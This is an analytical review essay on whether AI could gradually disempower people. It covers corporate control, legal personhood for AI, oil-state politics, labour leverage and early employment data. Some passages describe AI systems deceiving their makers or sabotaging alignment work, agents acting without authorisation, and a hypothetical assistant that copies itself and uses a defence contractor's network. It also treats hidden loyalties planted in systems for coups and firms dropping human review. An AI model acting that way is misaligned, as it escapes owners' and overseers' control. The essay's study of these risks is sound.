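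In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman takes Thomas Hobbes's 1651 description of the state as an "artificial man" almost literally. States and corporations make decisions, own property and borrow money, and they can outlive everyone in them. In 2015, for example, Britain finished repaying debts that included money it had borrowed in 1835 to compensate slave owners, a loan nobody alive had agreed to.

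Runciman describes the rise of modern states and corporations as a first "singularity", AI enthusiasts' word for the moment when machines surpass people. People gave these artificial agents great power and mostly became richer and healthier, though the agents also fought world wars and built nuclear weapons. States and corporations have relied on people to do their work, and Runciman's main worry is what they will do once they can use AI instead. This makes him the closest of these writers to Kulveit and colleagues.

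Farrell and Shalizi would resist calling markets and bureaucracies "agents", because they think neither has anything that deserves to be called an intention. Whether an institution is an agent hardly matters to the people it harms. It matters more for remedies, because people can sue a corporation or hold a state to its debts, but they cannot sue a market price.

### Societies ordered by scores

In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy describe a society that ranks people by their digital records and uses the rankings to determine what each person is offered. Credit scores are the most familiar case. Suppose two people each borrow $20,000 for a car over five years. The borrower with a good score pays 6% interest and repays about $23,200, while the one with a bad score pays 15% and repays about $28,500. Her higher monthly payments make her more likely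 to miss one, which would lower her score further.

Fourcade and Healy argue that such inequality is hard to challenge because each person's score seems to follow from her own behaviour, which makes the inequality look deserved. Scores have also helped people whom a prejudiced bank manager would have turned away. No one has to intend either overall result, since each lender only wants to avoid bad loans.

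### What would make this power legitimate?

The philosopher Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, asks when anyone is justified in exercising power through algorithms. "Governing the Algorithmic City", based on lectures he gave at Stanford in 2023, starts with how platforms mediate between people, determining whose posts a person sees and which driver collects which passenger. Laws usually punish people after they act, so a person can break an unjust law and defend herself in court. Software can remove that option by making the act impossible.

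Lazar thinks such power needs justification for what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. A social network that deletes threats, applies its rules consistently and hears appeals could meet the first two requirements. It could still fail the third, because the people it governs never authorised its executives to write the rules. In related work, Lazar argues that those who govern owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person a decision affects, because the community has to judge whether they are using their power properly.

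The third requirement is demanding. It would count against much of what large platforms do now, and many people would be no happier if governments wrote the rules on speech instead. But it fills a gap in the argument about relative disempowerment, where people stay comfortable while losing their say. Lazar could explain what was wrong with AI systems governing such people without anyone's authority, even if they governed well and nobody was poorer.

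### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most influential case against treating AI as unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

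*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. Researchers first invent a method, companies then turn it into products, and people and organisations slowly change how they work. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan uses software as an example. Language models were the invention, AI code editors were a product, and individuals who build their own simple apps are early adopters. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model doesn't immediately change how a hospital or a bank operates. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, said in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026) that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

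Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument separates capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human brains have barely changed in thousands of years, but technology has made people much more powerful. By the same reasoning, a very capable AI system has little power unless somebody provides it. A model might plan a factory better than any engineer but be unable to order the machines because nobody has given it a bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor want organisations to limit what AI systems may do, monitor and audit them, and install circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.

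The distinction is correct, but it doesn't settle much about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to give AI systems the bank account because doing so is profitable. A slow transition doesn't rule this out either. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting a gradual path to systems that could run a whole company without human input. If that interpretation is right, the two sides disagree less about where AI is heading than the word "normal" suggests.

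On competition, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that carelessness is often bad for business, and they cite self-driving cars. Cruise lost its California permit for driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its robotaxis, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. This incentive to be careful works when an accident is public and the company pays for it. Michigan's fraud software was wrong far more often than Cruise's cars, but claimants bore the cost and the state collected the fines, so the agency had little incentive to look for mistakes.

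### What they changed and defended in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their position more than they have revised it. In a joint November 2025 article, they and the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes AI rapidly surpassing people, agreed that AI this powerful would not be a normal technology if it were deployed soon. Narayanan still said in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the bottlenecks would take decades to overcome. An August 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, adds that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

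In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view on jobs but not on safety. He thought AI's unpredictable dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some models. They gave their fullest defence in reply, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month. They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal with a powerful model doesn't need to reorganise a company before attacking a hospital's computers. But they think restrictions would gain only a few months, because the techniques for building AI are well known and freely downloadable models soon catch up. Nuclear weapons are easier to restrict because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

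They would rather invest in resilience, which includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that this needs competent government, and that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking". This weakens their argument more than they seem to think, because they rely on institutions both to control AI and to repair the damage it does. If Hartzog and Silbey are even partly right that AI weakens institutions, the main protection against AI could get weaker as the need for it grows.

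### Do these systems still need people?

All these writers could accept that systems may drift away from what people want without anyone intending it. Farrell and Shalizi say that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies have often been indifferent to particular people, and sometimes hostile to them. They would probably say that the problem Kulveit and colleagues warn about began about two hundred years ago.

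The disagreement is about what kept the older systems tolerable. Farrell and colleagues credit additional institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, which appeared only because people inside and outside the older systems worked hard for them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those people succeeded because banks needed depositors and governments needed voters, which gave ordinary people something to withhold while they campaigned. If AI removes that dependence, earlier reforms are a poor guide to whether people can win similar ones again.

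This also affects when to act. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that laws against the catastrophic harms of human-level AI would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. Waiting makes sense if people will be as able to respond in twenty years as they are now, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Farrell and colleagues could reply with their own view that AI itself rests on human knowledge. They point out that writers and publishers have always fought over money, but neither could do without the other. Large models do depend on writers, but mostly on work that writers have already produced. The applicants whose old cover letters helped train a chatbot can't take them back, so their contribution gives them no bargaining power. Writers keep some bargaining power only if developers continue to need new work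 from them.

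## Do AI systems or their owners take the power?

If writers lose bargaining power because of a chatbot, someone else presumably gains it. Most scholars outside AI safety would say the chatbot company's owners do, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of that power could pass to AI systems.

The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate legal title to a company, control over what it does, and the benefit from it, which usually go together. The owner of a corner shop has all three. If a child inherits the shop, the child has title and benefit, while a guardian has control. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, used this example to argue that economists should study control separately from ownership. He also distinguished control, which belongs to whoever can choose the company's directors, from management, which is running the business.

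Owners could let an AI system set every price and sign every contract without losing control in Means's sense, as long as they could still replace the system or change its goals.

### Shareholders who owned but did not control

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, made the separation of ownership from control famous. The Pennsylvania Railroad was one of the clearest cases. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder, an employees' savings association, held 0.34% of the shares, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. No director held even 0.1%. Yet the directors could practically choose their own successors. A small shareholder's vote made no difference, so most either didn't vote or signed a form letting a management-appointed committee vote for them. Berle and Means judged that management controlled 44% of the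 200 largest American companies in this way.

Owners could still win a fight for control if they were rich enough. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. tried to remove Colonel Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, over deals connected with the Teapot Dome oil scandal. Rockefeller held 14.5% of the votes and had dominated the company for years. Stewart refused to resign, and the board supported him. He denied Rockefeller the use of the company's system for collecting votes and appealed to the 16,000 employees who owned shares. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers and won with 59% of all the votes. Means wondered whether anyone with less money and prestige could have done the same.

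An AI system in Stewart's position would have no shares and no friends on the board, which should make it easier to remove. But Rockefeller could learn about Stewart's conduct from Senate hearings and find another oilman to run the company. If a company had no experienced staff left, its owners might need a second AI system to judge the first one's work and replace it. That would work if several developers sold good systems, but it would help much less if all the systems had the same fault.

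Shareholders who lost control usually kept the benefit. A later book chapter, also called *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, describes how economists came to treat the firm as an entity whose one goal was to maximise its own value, whatever individual shareholders might want. On this view, a shareholder with no say has lost little as long as her shares do well. That is true if she cares only about money, but not if she also wants the company to stop selling weapons.

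### Why owners might keep the power

AI systems can't own property. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must be human, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*. Companies also choose the goals they train a model towards, and they can retrain it, replace it or switch it off.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, develops this argument by tracing who would receive the income. If people no longer earn wages and AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The law might one day let AI systems earn wages, but developers could make more copies whenever those wages rose above the cost of computing. Competition between the copies would then push wages back down to roughly that cost, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could also tax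 AI systems' earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. The notes argue that wealth is likely to become very concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, but that this gives no reason to expect humanity as a whole to lose it. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income similarly goes to the owners of computing power.

This argument is mostly about who holds legal title and who benefits. An owner might receive all of a company's profit and still be unable to make it do anything except pursue profit.

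Owning a lot at the start also doesn't guarantee keeping power while the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The aristocrats could keep their land and still fall behind, because the growth was happening elsewhere. But they lost power to other people, so the example gives at least as much support to the view that humans will keep power.

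### Why owners might lose control anyway

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to AI systems, and they add two less obvious pressures. Employers have to pay people a minimum wage, make social security contributions and meet safety rules, while AI systems carry few comparable costs. Employers also stop training people for a task once they expect to automate it. A bank might stop hiring junior credit analysts because it expects software to assess loans within a few years. Ten years later, it may have no senior analysts who can judge the software's assessments. The bank's shareholders would still own it, but they would find it hard to put people back in charge of lending.

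*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition rewards delegating to AI systems but denies that it rewards giving them property. An owner can stay competitive by letting her AI systems make as much money as possible without supervision and collecting the profits. Delegation might even increase her effective control, as hiring a manager more competent than herself would. The paper warns that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be "a grave mistake".

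The outcome then depends on whether the systems keep serving their owner when nobody is checking. The notes argue that AI probably would not remain slightly misaligned for long, since companies would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. Nearly reliable systems would help fix the remaining misalignment, while systems that sabotaged the work would pose the familiar danger of AI that deceives its makers. This argument assumes that companies want to fix the problem, but a company whose chatbot keeps customers by flattering them may consider it perfectly well aligned.

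In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents had acted without authorisation. These incidents could be evidence either that the companies were negligent or that their control was weakening.

Some policy scholars think AI systems already hold power of their own. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that certain advanced systems have become "de facto centers of power" and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They point out that AI systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with very little human involvement. Like Runciman's description of states and corporations as artificial agents, their claim is about what the systems do, and it doesn't require them to be conscious or legal persons.

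A system can affect thousands of people without holding power over its owner. If a bank can replace its loan software next month, the applicants' problem is mainly with the bank. Calling the software an actor could help the bank avoid blame. That label fits much better if the bank has tried to replace the software and can't.

### An illustration: two firms, one without human review

In an example with invented growth rates, two firms each start out worth $1 billion. One has people review its AI systems' important decisions and grows by 10% a year, reaching $6.7 billion after 20 years. The other has dropped human review and grows faster.

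| Yearly growth of the firm without review | Its value after 20 years | Its share of the two firms' joint value |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $9.6 billion | 59% |
| 15% | $16.4 billion | 71% |
| 30% | $190 billion | 97% |

If the firm without review grows 12% a year, both firms are still large after 20 years, and it would need about 122 years to reach 90% of their combined value. If it grows 30% a year, it would need only about 13 years. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is much more urgent if human review slows growth a lot than if it slows growth only a little.

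The law can change the result. If the faster firm's mistakes each year cost other people 2% of its value at the start of the year, and courts make the firm pay, its growth falls from 12% to 10% and it loses its advantage. If the firm were growing at 30%, the damages would have to be 20% of its value to have the same effect. A law could instead require every firm to keep human review, which would remove the advantage whatever its size. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it. Countries that adopt the rule may also fall behind those that don't.

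People own both firms entirely throughout the illustration, so the 97% figure does not measure a change in ownership. Anyone with shares in the slower firm can sell them and buy shares in the faster one. The illustration is about control, and it shows how most business could come to happen without human review while property rights stayed exactly as they were.

It also assumes that dropping review helps a firm for 20 years in a row. But in the self-driving car business, the cautious Waymo expanded while Cruise lost its permit. How much a firm loses by keeping human review is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a lot between a trading desk and a hospital.

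### Why power might stay with a few people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that if developers solve alignment, all of humanity losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that, with alignment solved, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments could each ask a truthful AI adviser whether the present course would leave them disempowered. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. It is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control.

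The First World War is at least one reason to be less confident. The emperors of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia were a very small group who shared an obvious interest in keeping their thrones. In February 1914 a former interior minister warned Nicholas II of Russia that war with Germany could end in revolution. The three empires went to war that summer anyway, and by the end of 1918 all three dynasties had fallen. Truthful AI advisers might do better than the former minister did, but rulers could still ignore them.

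The notes also describe a world in which coordination fails. It has around 20 leading AI developers in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading developers' models for customers. Many customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. A sensible minority wants truthful systems and invests its savings carefully, but it is less keen to use AI or start AI companies, so its share of the economy shrinks. This market is much more competitive than the one with a few dozen people in charge, so the number of independent developers affects which future is more likely.

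Power could become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it, if the rich simply let markets take their course. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study the deliberate route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). People who seize a government have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and advanced AI could take their place. The report identifies three dangers:

- A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law.
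- Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army or a ministry then uses.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and to check systems for hidden loyalties. They also want to stop any one person from directing the most capable systems alone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes coups as the more worrying route because they would concentrate power even further than market forces would. Legal title would be worth little after a successful coup, since the new ruler could decide who owned what. But he would depend completely on his AI systems continuing to obey him.

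### Making AI systems legal persons

The law could also give AI systems some of the rights that corporations have. The European Parliament suggested a version of this idea in 2017, with liability for "electronic persons". Arbel and his co-authors have a more detailed proposal, which they introduce with a story set in 2030. A man's AI assistant offers to speed up his internet connection, and he agrees. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, FBI agents tell him his home has been using a defence contractor's network. He can't find out which system was responsible, and some of the systems no longer exist.

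Arbel and colleagues propose a solution called the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Whenever an AI system acted for the company, it would have to present a digital certificate that others could check against a public register. A victim could then trace the act to a company with assets and to the people who own it. They think that private demand for this system won't be enough and that the law should eventually require it for AI agents that deal with the public.

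They also argue that an A-corp would respond to legal penalties even if its AI systems felt nothing, because pursuing any goal takes resources. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and causes $200,000 of damage. If a court makes it pay, its managers have a fifth less to spend on their goals, which gives them a reason to be careful. The incentive is weaker for very large harms. If the same company could cause $50 million of damage, it would still have only $1 million to lose.

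A-corps would separate control from legal ownership by design. Arbel and colleagues expect each company's goals to generally match those of its senior AI managers. An owner could withdraw the profits and close the company, but they suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let its AI systems spend some of the company's money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

Arbel and colleagues discuss the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment. They reply that the gains from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could keep A-corps out of critical sectors or limit their size. These are sensible policies, but they assume that voters will keep their political power, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Refusing to make AI systems legal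 persons would not solve the problem either, since they could still run ordinary corporations.

### One loss after the other

Most people could lose power to owners first, and the owners could lose it to AI systems later. Companies would replace their workers with AI, and nearly all income would go to shareholders. To compete, the companies would then remove their remaining managers, until nobody understood the business well enough to take back control.

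The history of the corporation suggests that the two losses can happen at the same time. Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, notes that Means's statistics showed industry becoming concentrated in fewer companies while shareholders were losing control of them. Corporate lawyers mostly remember the second finding, and Tsuk (2005) finds it surprising that they have forgotten Berle and Means's warning about corporate power.

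The first loss is easier to predict with AI, because a small minority already owns most capital and needs only to keep it. The second also requires AI systems that are good enough to make human managers a handicap, yet unreliable enough to stop serving their owners. The first loss could make the second more or less likely. A small group of owners could agree to slow down more easily than thousands of competing firms. But a ruler who had replaced his army and civil service with AI systems would have nobody to turn to if the systems stopped obeying him.

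### Measurements that would tell them apart

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose regularly measuring who holds power over AI. The index would compare at least universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair, it would record one group's resources, how it can use them on the other, which of the other's actions it can influence and by how much, and what both sides give up. For example, a technology company with a lot of computing power could offer it to a university laboratory, which might then choose research projects that suit the company. The index doesn't exist yet. Kim and colleagues want experts from all four groups to decide what it includes through repeated anonymous surveys, so that the most powerful participants don't dominate.

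Such an index could show whether technology companies were gaining power over everyone else. But it defines power as a relation between human actors and, by design, leaves out the power of algorithms. If a company's AI systems became more influential while the company lost control of them, the index would probably show the company getting stronger.

Separate measurements of title, benefit and control would be more useful here:

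- **Voting rights:** what share of the votes in AI companies and large data centre owners the biggest shareholders hold.
- **Income:** how much of the income from AI goes to the richest 1% of people, and how much AI systems reinvest in projects that no owner or director chose.
- **Unsupervised spending:** how much money AI systems commit without a person's approval, which Kulveit and colleagues also propose to track.
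- **Overrides:** how often people reject an AI system's recommendation, and whether they have any information that did not come from the system itself.
- **Replacement:** how long a company takes, in a planned test, to switch to another AI system or to manage without one.

If owners are taking the power, their share of votes and income should rise while they can still override or replace AI systems. If AI systems are taking it, overrides and replacements should start to fail even for the largest shareholders, perhaps while their dividends are still growing. Replacement tests would probably be the most informative, and companies could start running them now. Unsupervised spending is easier to count but harder to interpret, since an owner who could stop it at any time might choose to let it grow.

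## Does political power depend on being needed as a worker?

Most people own too few shares to influence how any company uses AI. Kulveit and colleagues think they have had influence anyway, mostly because economies and states need their work. If that is right, AI that replaces workers endangers democracy as well as wages. But gig nurses have little power even though hospitals badly need them, so being needed can't be the whole explanation.

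### What the 60% and 70% figures show

Kulveit and colleagues see the American economy as one in which people produce things for other people, since 60% of GDP goes to workers and consumers spend 70%. Workers and consumers are mostly the same people, so if AI took over the work, both figures would fall unless governments gave people money.

This is a good argument about income, but it doesn't show that workers have power. About a third of American workers belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, compared with about a tenth today. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of GDP at around 60% in both periods. Workers can evidently keep most of their share of GDP while losing much of their ability to act together.

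In discussing states, Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers needed taxes and soldiers for their wars and had to give something in return. They add that the need for educated workers helped push South Korea and Taiwan towards democracy.

Britain's 1918 voting reform partly supports Tilly's argument. During a war for which the state conscripted millions of men, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to those aged 19 or over who had served in the war. It also gave the vote to many women aged 30 or over, but most of the women who had made shells in munitions factories were younger and had to wait until 1928.

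### Elites who feared revolution

Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue instead, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote mainly to prevent revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, said this was his aim.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites threatened with revolution give up power, rather than just handing out money, because nobody would believe the payments would last. Suppose national income is $100 billion a year, of which the elite keep $70 billion. A revolution would destroy 40% of the economy but leave the other $60 billion a year to everyone else. People can organise a revolution in only about one year in ten, perhaps after a bad harvest. Even if the elite hand over the whole $100 billion in that year, people expect only $30 billion in each of the other nine, for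 an average of $37 billion, so they would do better to revolt. If they get the vote and use it to secure $65 billion every year, they have no reason to revolt, and the elite keep $35 billion.

In this theory, people win the vote because they could overthrow the government, and unemployed people can do that too. Elites can also choose repression, but soldiers may refuse to shoot. AI could remove that risk, so automating armies and police would matter more than automating offices. The gradual disempowerment argument could therefore hold even if political power doesn't depend on being needed as a worker.

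The theory explains men's suffrage better than women's, since few governments expected women to overthrow them. Extending the vote makes a promise more believable but not permanent. In a 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson used the theory's reasoning to explain coups, in which elites take power back because they lose too much under democracy.

### Does oil income make governments ignore people?

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect states and companies that get their income from labour-replacing AI to have as little reason to invest in people as oil-funded governments have. Educating a child is a poor investment for a state if she will never earn wages it can tax. The series includes a reworked version of an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, in which the main worry is that society would have less reason to care about people at all,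 rather than inequality between them.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, spend generously on supporters and pay for more police and soldiers.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using some data going back to 1800, so that lasting differences in religion, geography or colonial history cancel out. If oil harms democracy, a country should be less democratic after its oil income rises than it otherwise would have been. They found no such systematic tendency.

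Andersen and Ross (2014, *The Big Oil Change*) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as producers. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

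They attribute the change to who received the oil money. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments there gained large oil incomes of their own only after they nationalised the industry or forced better contracts. Most of the years since 1800 can therefore provide little evidence about states that live on oil. As late as 1949, only four countries produced significant amounts.

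Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the histories of 53 resource-reliant states. Most had become more democratic, so Haber and Menaldo counted 45 of them as helped or unaffected by their resources. But a state can become more democratic even if oil holds it back. If an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while similar states without oil rise from 20 to 50, oil may have kept its score 20 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

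Although a turning point proposed after seeing the data deserves a little suspicion, the result holds for any break between 1982 and 1990, and the nationalisations give a good reason to expect one. Ross (2013) reviewed the wider research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

That doesn't fully support the argument about AI, because a dictator who uses oil money to stay in power is different from an established democracy that stops listening to voters because it has found a new source of income. Norway found a great deal of oil and stayed democratic. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine contrast Norway with Congo, but one reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference.

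AI income also differs from oil income. Oil stays in the ground until somebody pumps it out, whereas an AI developer must keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors. Also, private companies, not governments, collect most AI revenue. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political danger from oil came when the state collected the money. A government that relied on heavy taxes on AI companies would resemble the oil states of the 1980s more than today's governments do, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry about redistribution.

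### Needed and powerless

In 1860 the American South held nearly four million people in slavery. The cotton they grew made up more than half of US exports, but they had no vote and no legal right to leave. The constitution counted three-fifths of them when dividing House seats among the states, which gave their owners more power in Washington.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply, with some justification, that enslaved people still had some influence because slaveholders needed them. During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands escaped to Union lines, which deprived the Confederacy of workers, and about 180,000 Black men joined the Union army. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois called the escapes a general strike. But slavery had by then lasted more than two centuries, and enslaved people could withdraw their labour much more easily once there was an army to run to.

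The later disenfranchisement of Black men in the South is stronger evidence against the premise. They gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870, and federal troops helped enforce it for a time. After the federal government stopped protecting them, southern states took the vote away through violence, literacy tests and new constitutions. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Landowners needed Black farm workers just as much in 1904, and the law had made those workers easier to control.

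Employers sometimes coerce workers because they need their labour. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. In England, wages rose despite laws meant to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later bound peasants more tightly to their estates. The historian Robert Brenner argued that peasants in the west had stronger village communities and could resist their lords together. If he was right, scarcity gave peasants in both regions bargaining power, but only those in the west were organised enough to use it.

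Qatar is a modern example. Foreigners make up more than 90% of its workforce, and the law does not let them form unions. Qatari citizens receive free health care and education and often well-paid government jobs, even though the economy hardly needs their labour. But they too have little say in how the state governs. Data workers abroad are more like Qatar's foreign workers, since AI developers need them as a group but can replace any one of them.

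### Served without being needed

Pensioners are the best counterexample in a democracy to the idea that political power depends on being needed as a worker. Few employers need them, yet governments spend large sums on their incomes and health care. They also vote at high rates, with about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voting in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25.

Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) argues that Social Security, the American public pension, helped to create older people's political power by giving them the money and free time to take part in politics and a shared interest to defend. In 1981 President Reagan proposed deep cuts for people who retired early. Older voters were furious, and the Senate voted 96–0 against treating early retirees unfairly. People who depend on state payments can therefore gain leverage over the state,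 rather than inevitably lose it, if they have votes and organise around the payments.

A defender of the premise could answer that pensioners benefit from living among workers. Their children vote for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and the state that pays the pensions still needs taxpayers and soldiers. Pensioners therefore show that a group can have power without being needed, but not that a whole population could, since no democracy has ever been in that situation.

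Being needed as a worker is not enough to secure political power, and some groups have power without it. It helps people who can refuse to work without losing everything, which usually takes organisation and legal protection. Once they have won a right, they may keep it after their labour is no longer needed, but they can also lose it while their labour is still needed, as happened in Louisiana.

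### The 2023 writers' strike

The Hollywood writers' strike is a clear case of workers using their leverage against AI while they had it. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work on 2 May 2023, partly to win limits on AI. The studios had offered only annual meetings to discuss new technology.

The writers' strike lasted 148 days. Late-night talk shows went off the air immediately, and film and television actors began their own strike in July, which stopped productions that already had scripts. The studios eventually agreed that AI could not count as a writer, that they could not make writers use it, and that they had to tell writers when material they handed over came from AI. Writers keep their full credit and pay if they rewrite an AI draft, and many television series must employ a minimum number of writers.

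The writers had several advantages that gig nurses lack. Nearly all established screenwriters belonged to the guild, and American law protected their right to strike together. The law lets employers hire replacements during such a strike, but the guild had warned that it would refuse membership to anyone who took the work, so a young writer who wanted a Hollywood career had a strong reason to turn it down.

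That threat has no effect on software. In 2023, language models could not write a usable television series, so the studios had no good substitute for writers. If studios can eventually get an acceptable script without a writer, a strike will cost them much less, and the guild will have to defend its rules with whatever other support it has. A contract can preserve some of the workers' leverage until it expires.

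### Are employers starting to need fewer people?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

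Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest, leaving the exposed group 19% smaller than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and it is smaller in national surveys. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, summarise other research in which remote work explains part of the decline. A study of job advertisements in 110 economies found that demand fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior workers than for senior ones.

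New graduates also have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, at 5.7% against 4.1% in June 2026, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment that summer compared with earlier summers. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment had also risen among young people without degrees, which makes AI a less likely cause.

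These findings can be reconciled. A graduate who manages a shop because she can't find work as a programmer is missing from an occupation exposed to AI, but she is not unemployed. AI could therefore be closing off some careers without making many people jobless.

The most careful evidence on firms that adopted AI comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Young workers' employment was falling in occupations exposed to AI there too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not drive the decline.

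The Danish data end in December 2024, when AI systems were much worse at working on their own than they are now. More recent figures also show no job losses at the heaviest users of AI. In a study of more than 21,000 American firms reported by NPR, entry-level employment grew by 12% over two years at those that invested most in AI. But growing companies may simply buy more of everything, including AI. Comparing firms can also miss jobs lost elsewhere, for example when a company that uses AI takes customers from one that does not.

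Managers expect the effect to grow. Leaders of 1,435 German firms told Rost and Stephany that AI would reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. In an experiment within the survey, managers were clearly less willing to use AI instead of a new junior employee when the work required judgement. This fits the task model, since the beginners' protection came from the kind of task they would do, and it could weaken as AI gets better at those tasks.

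### What job figures can show about power

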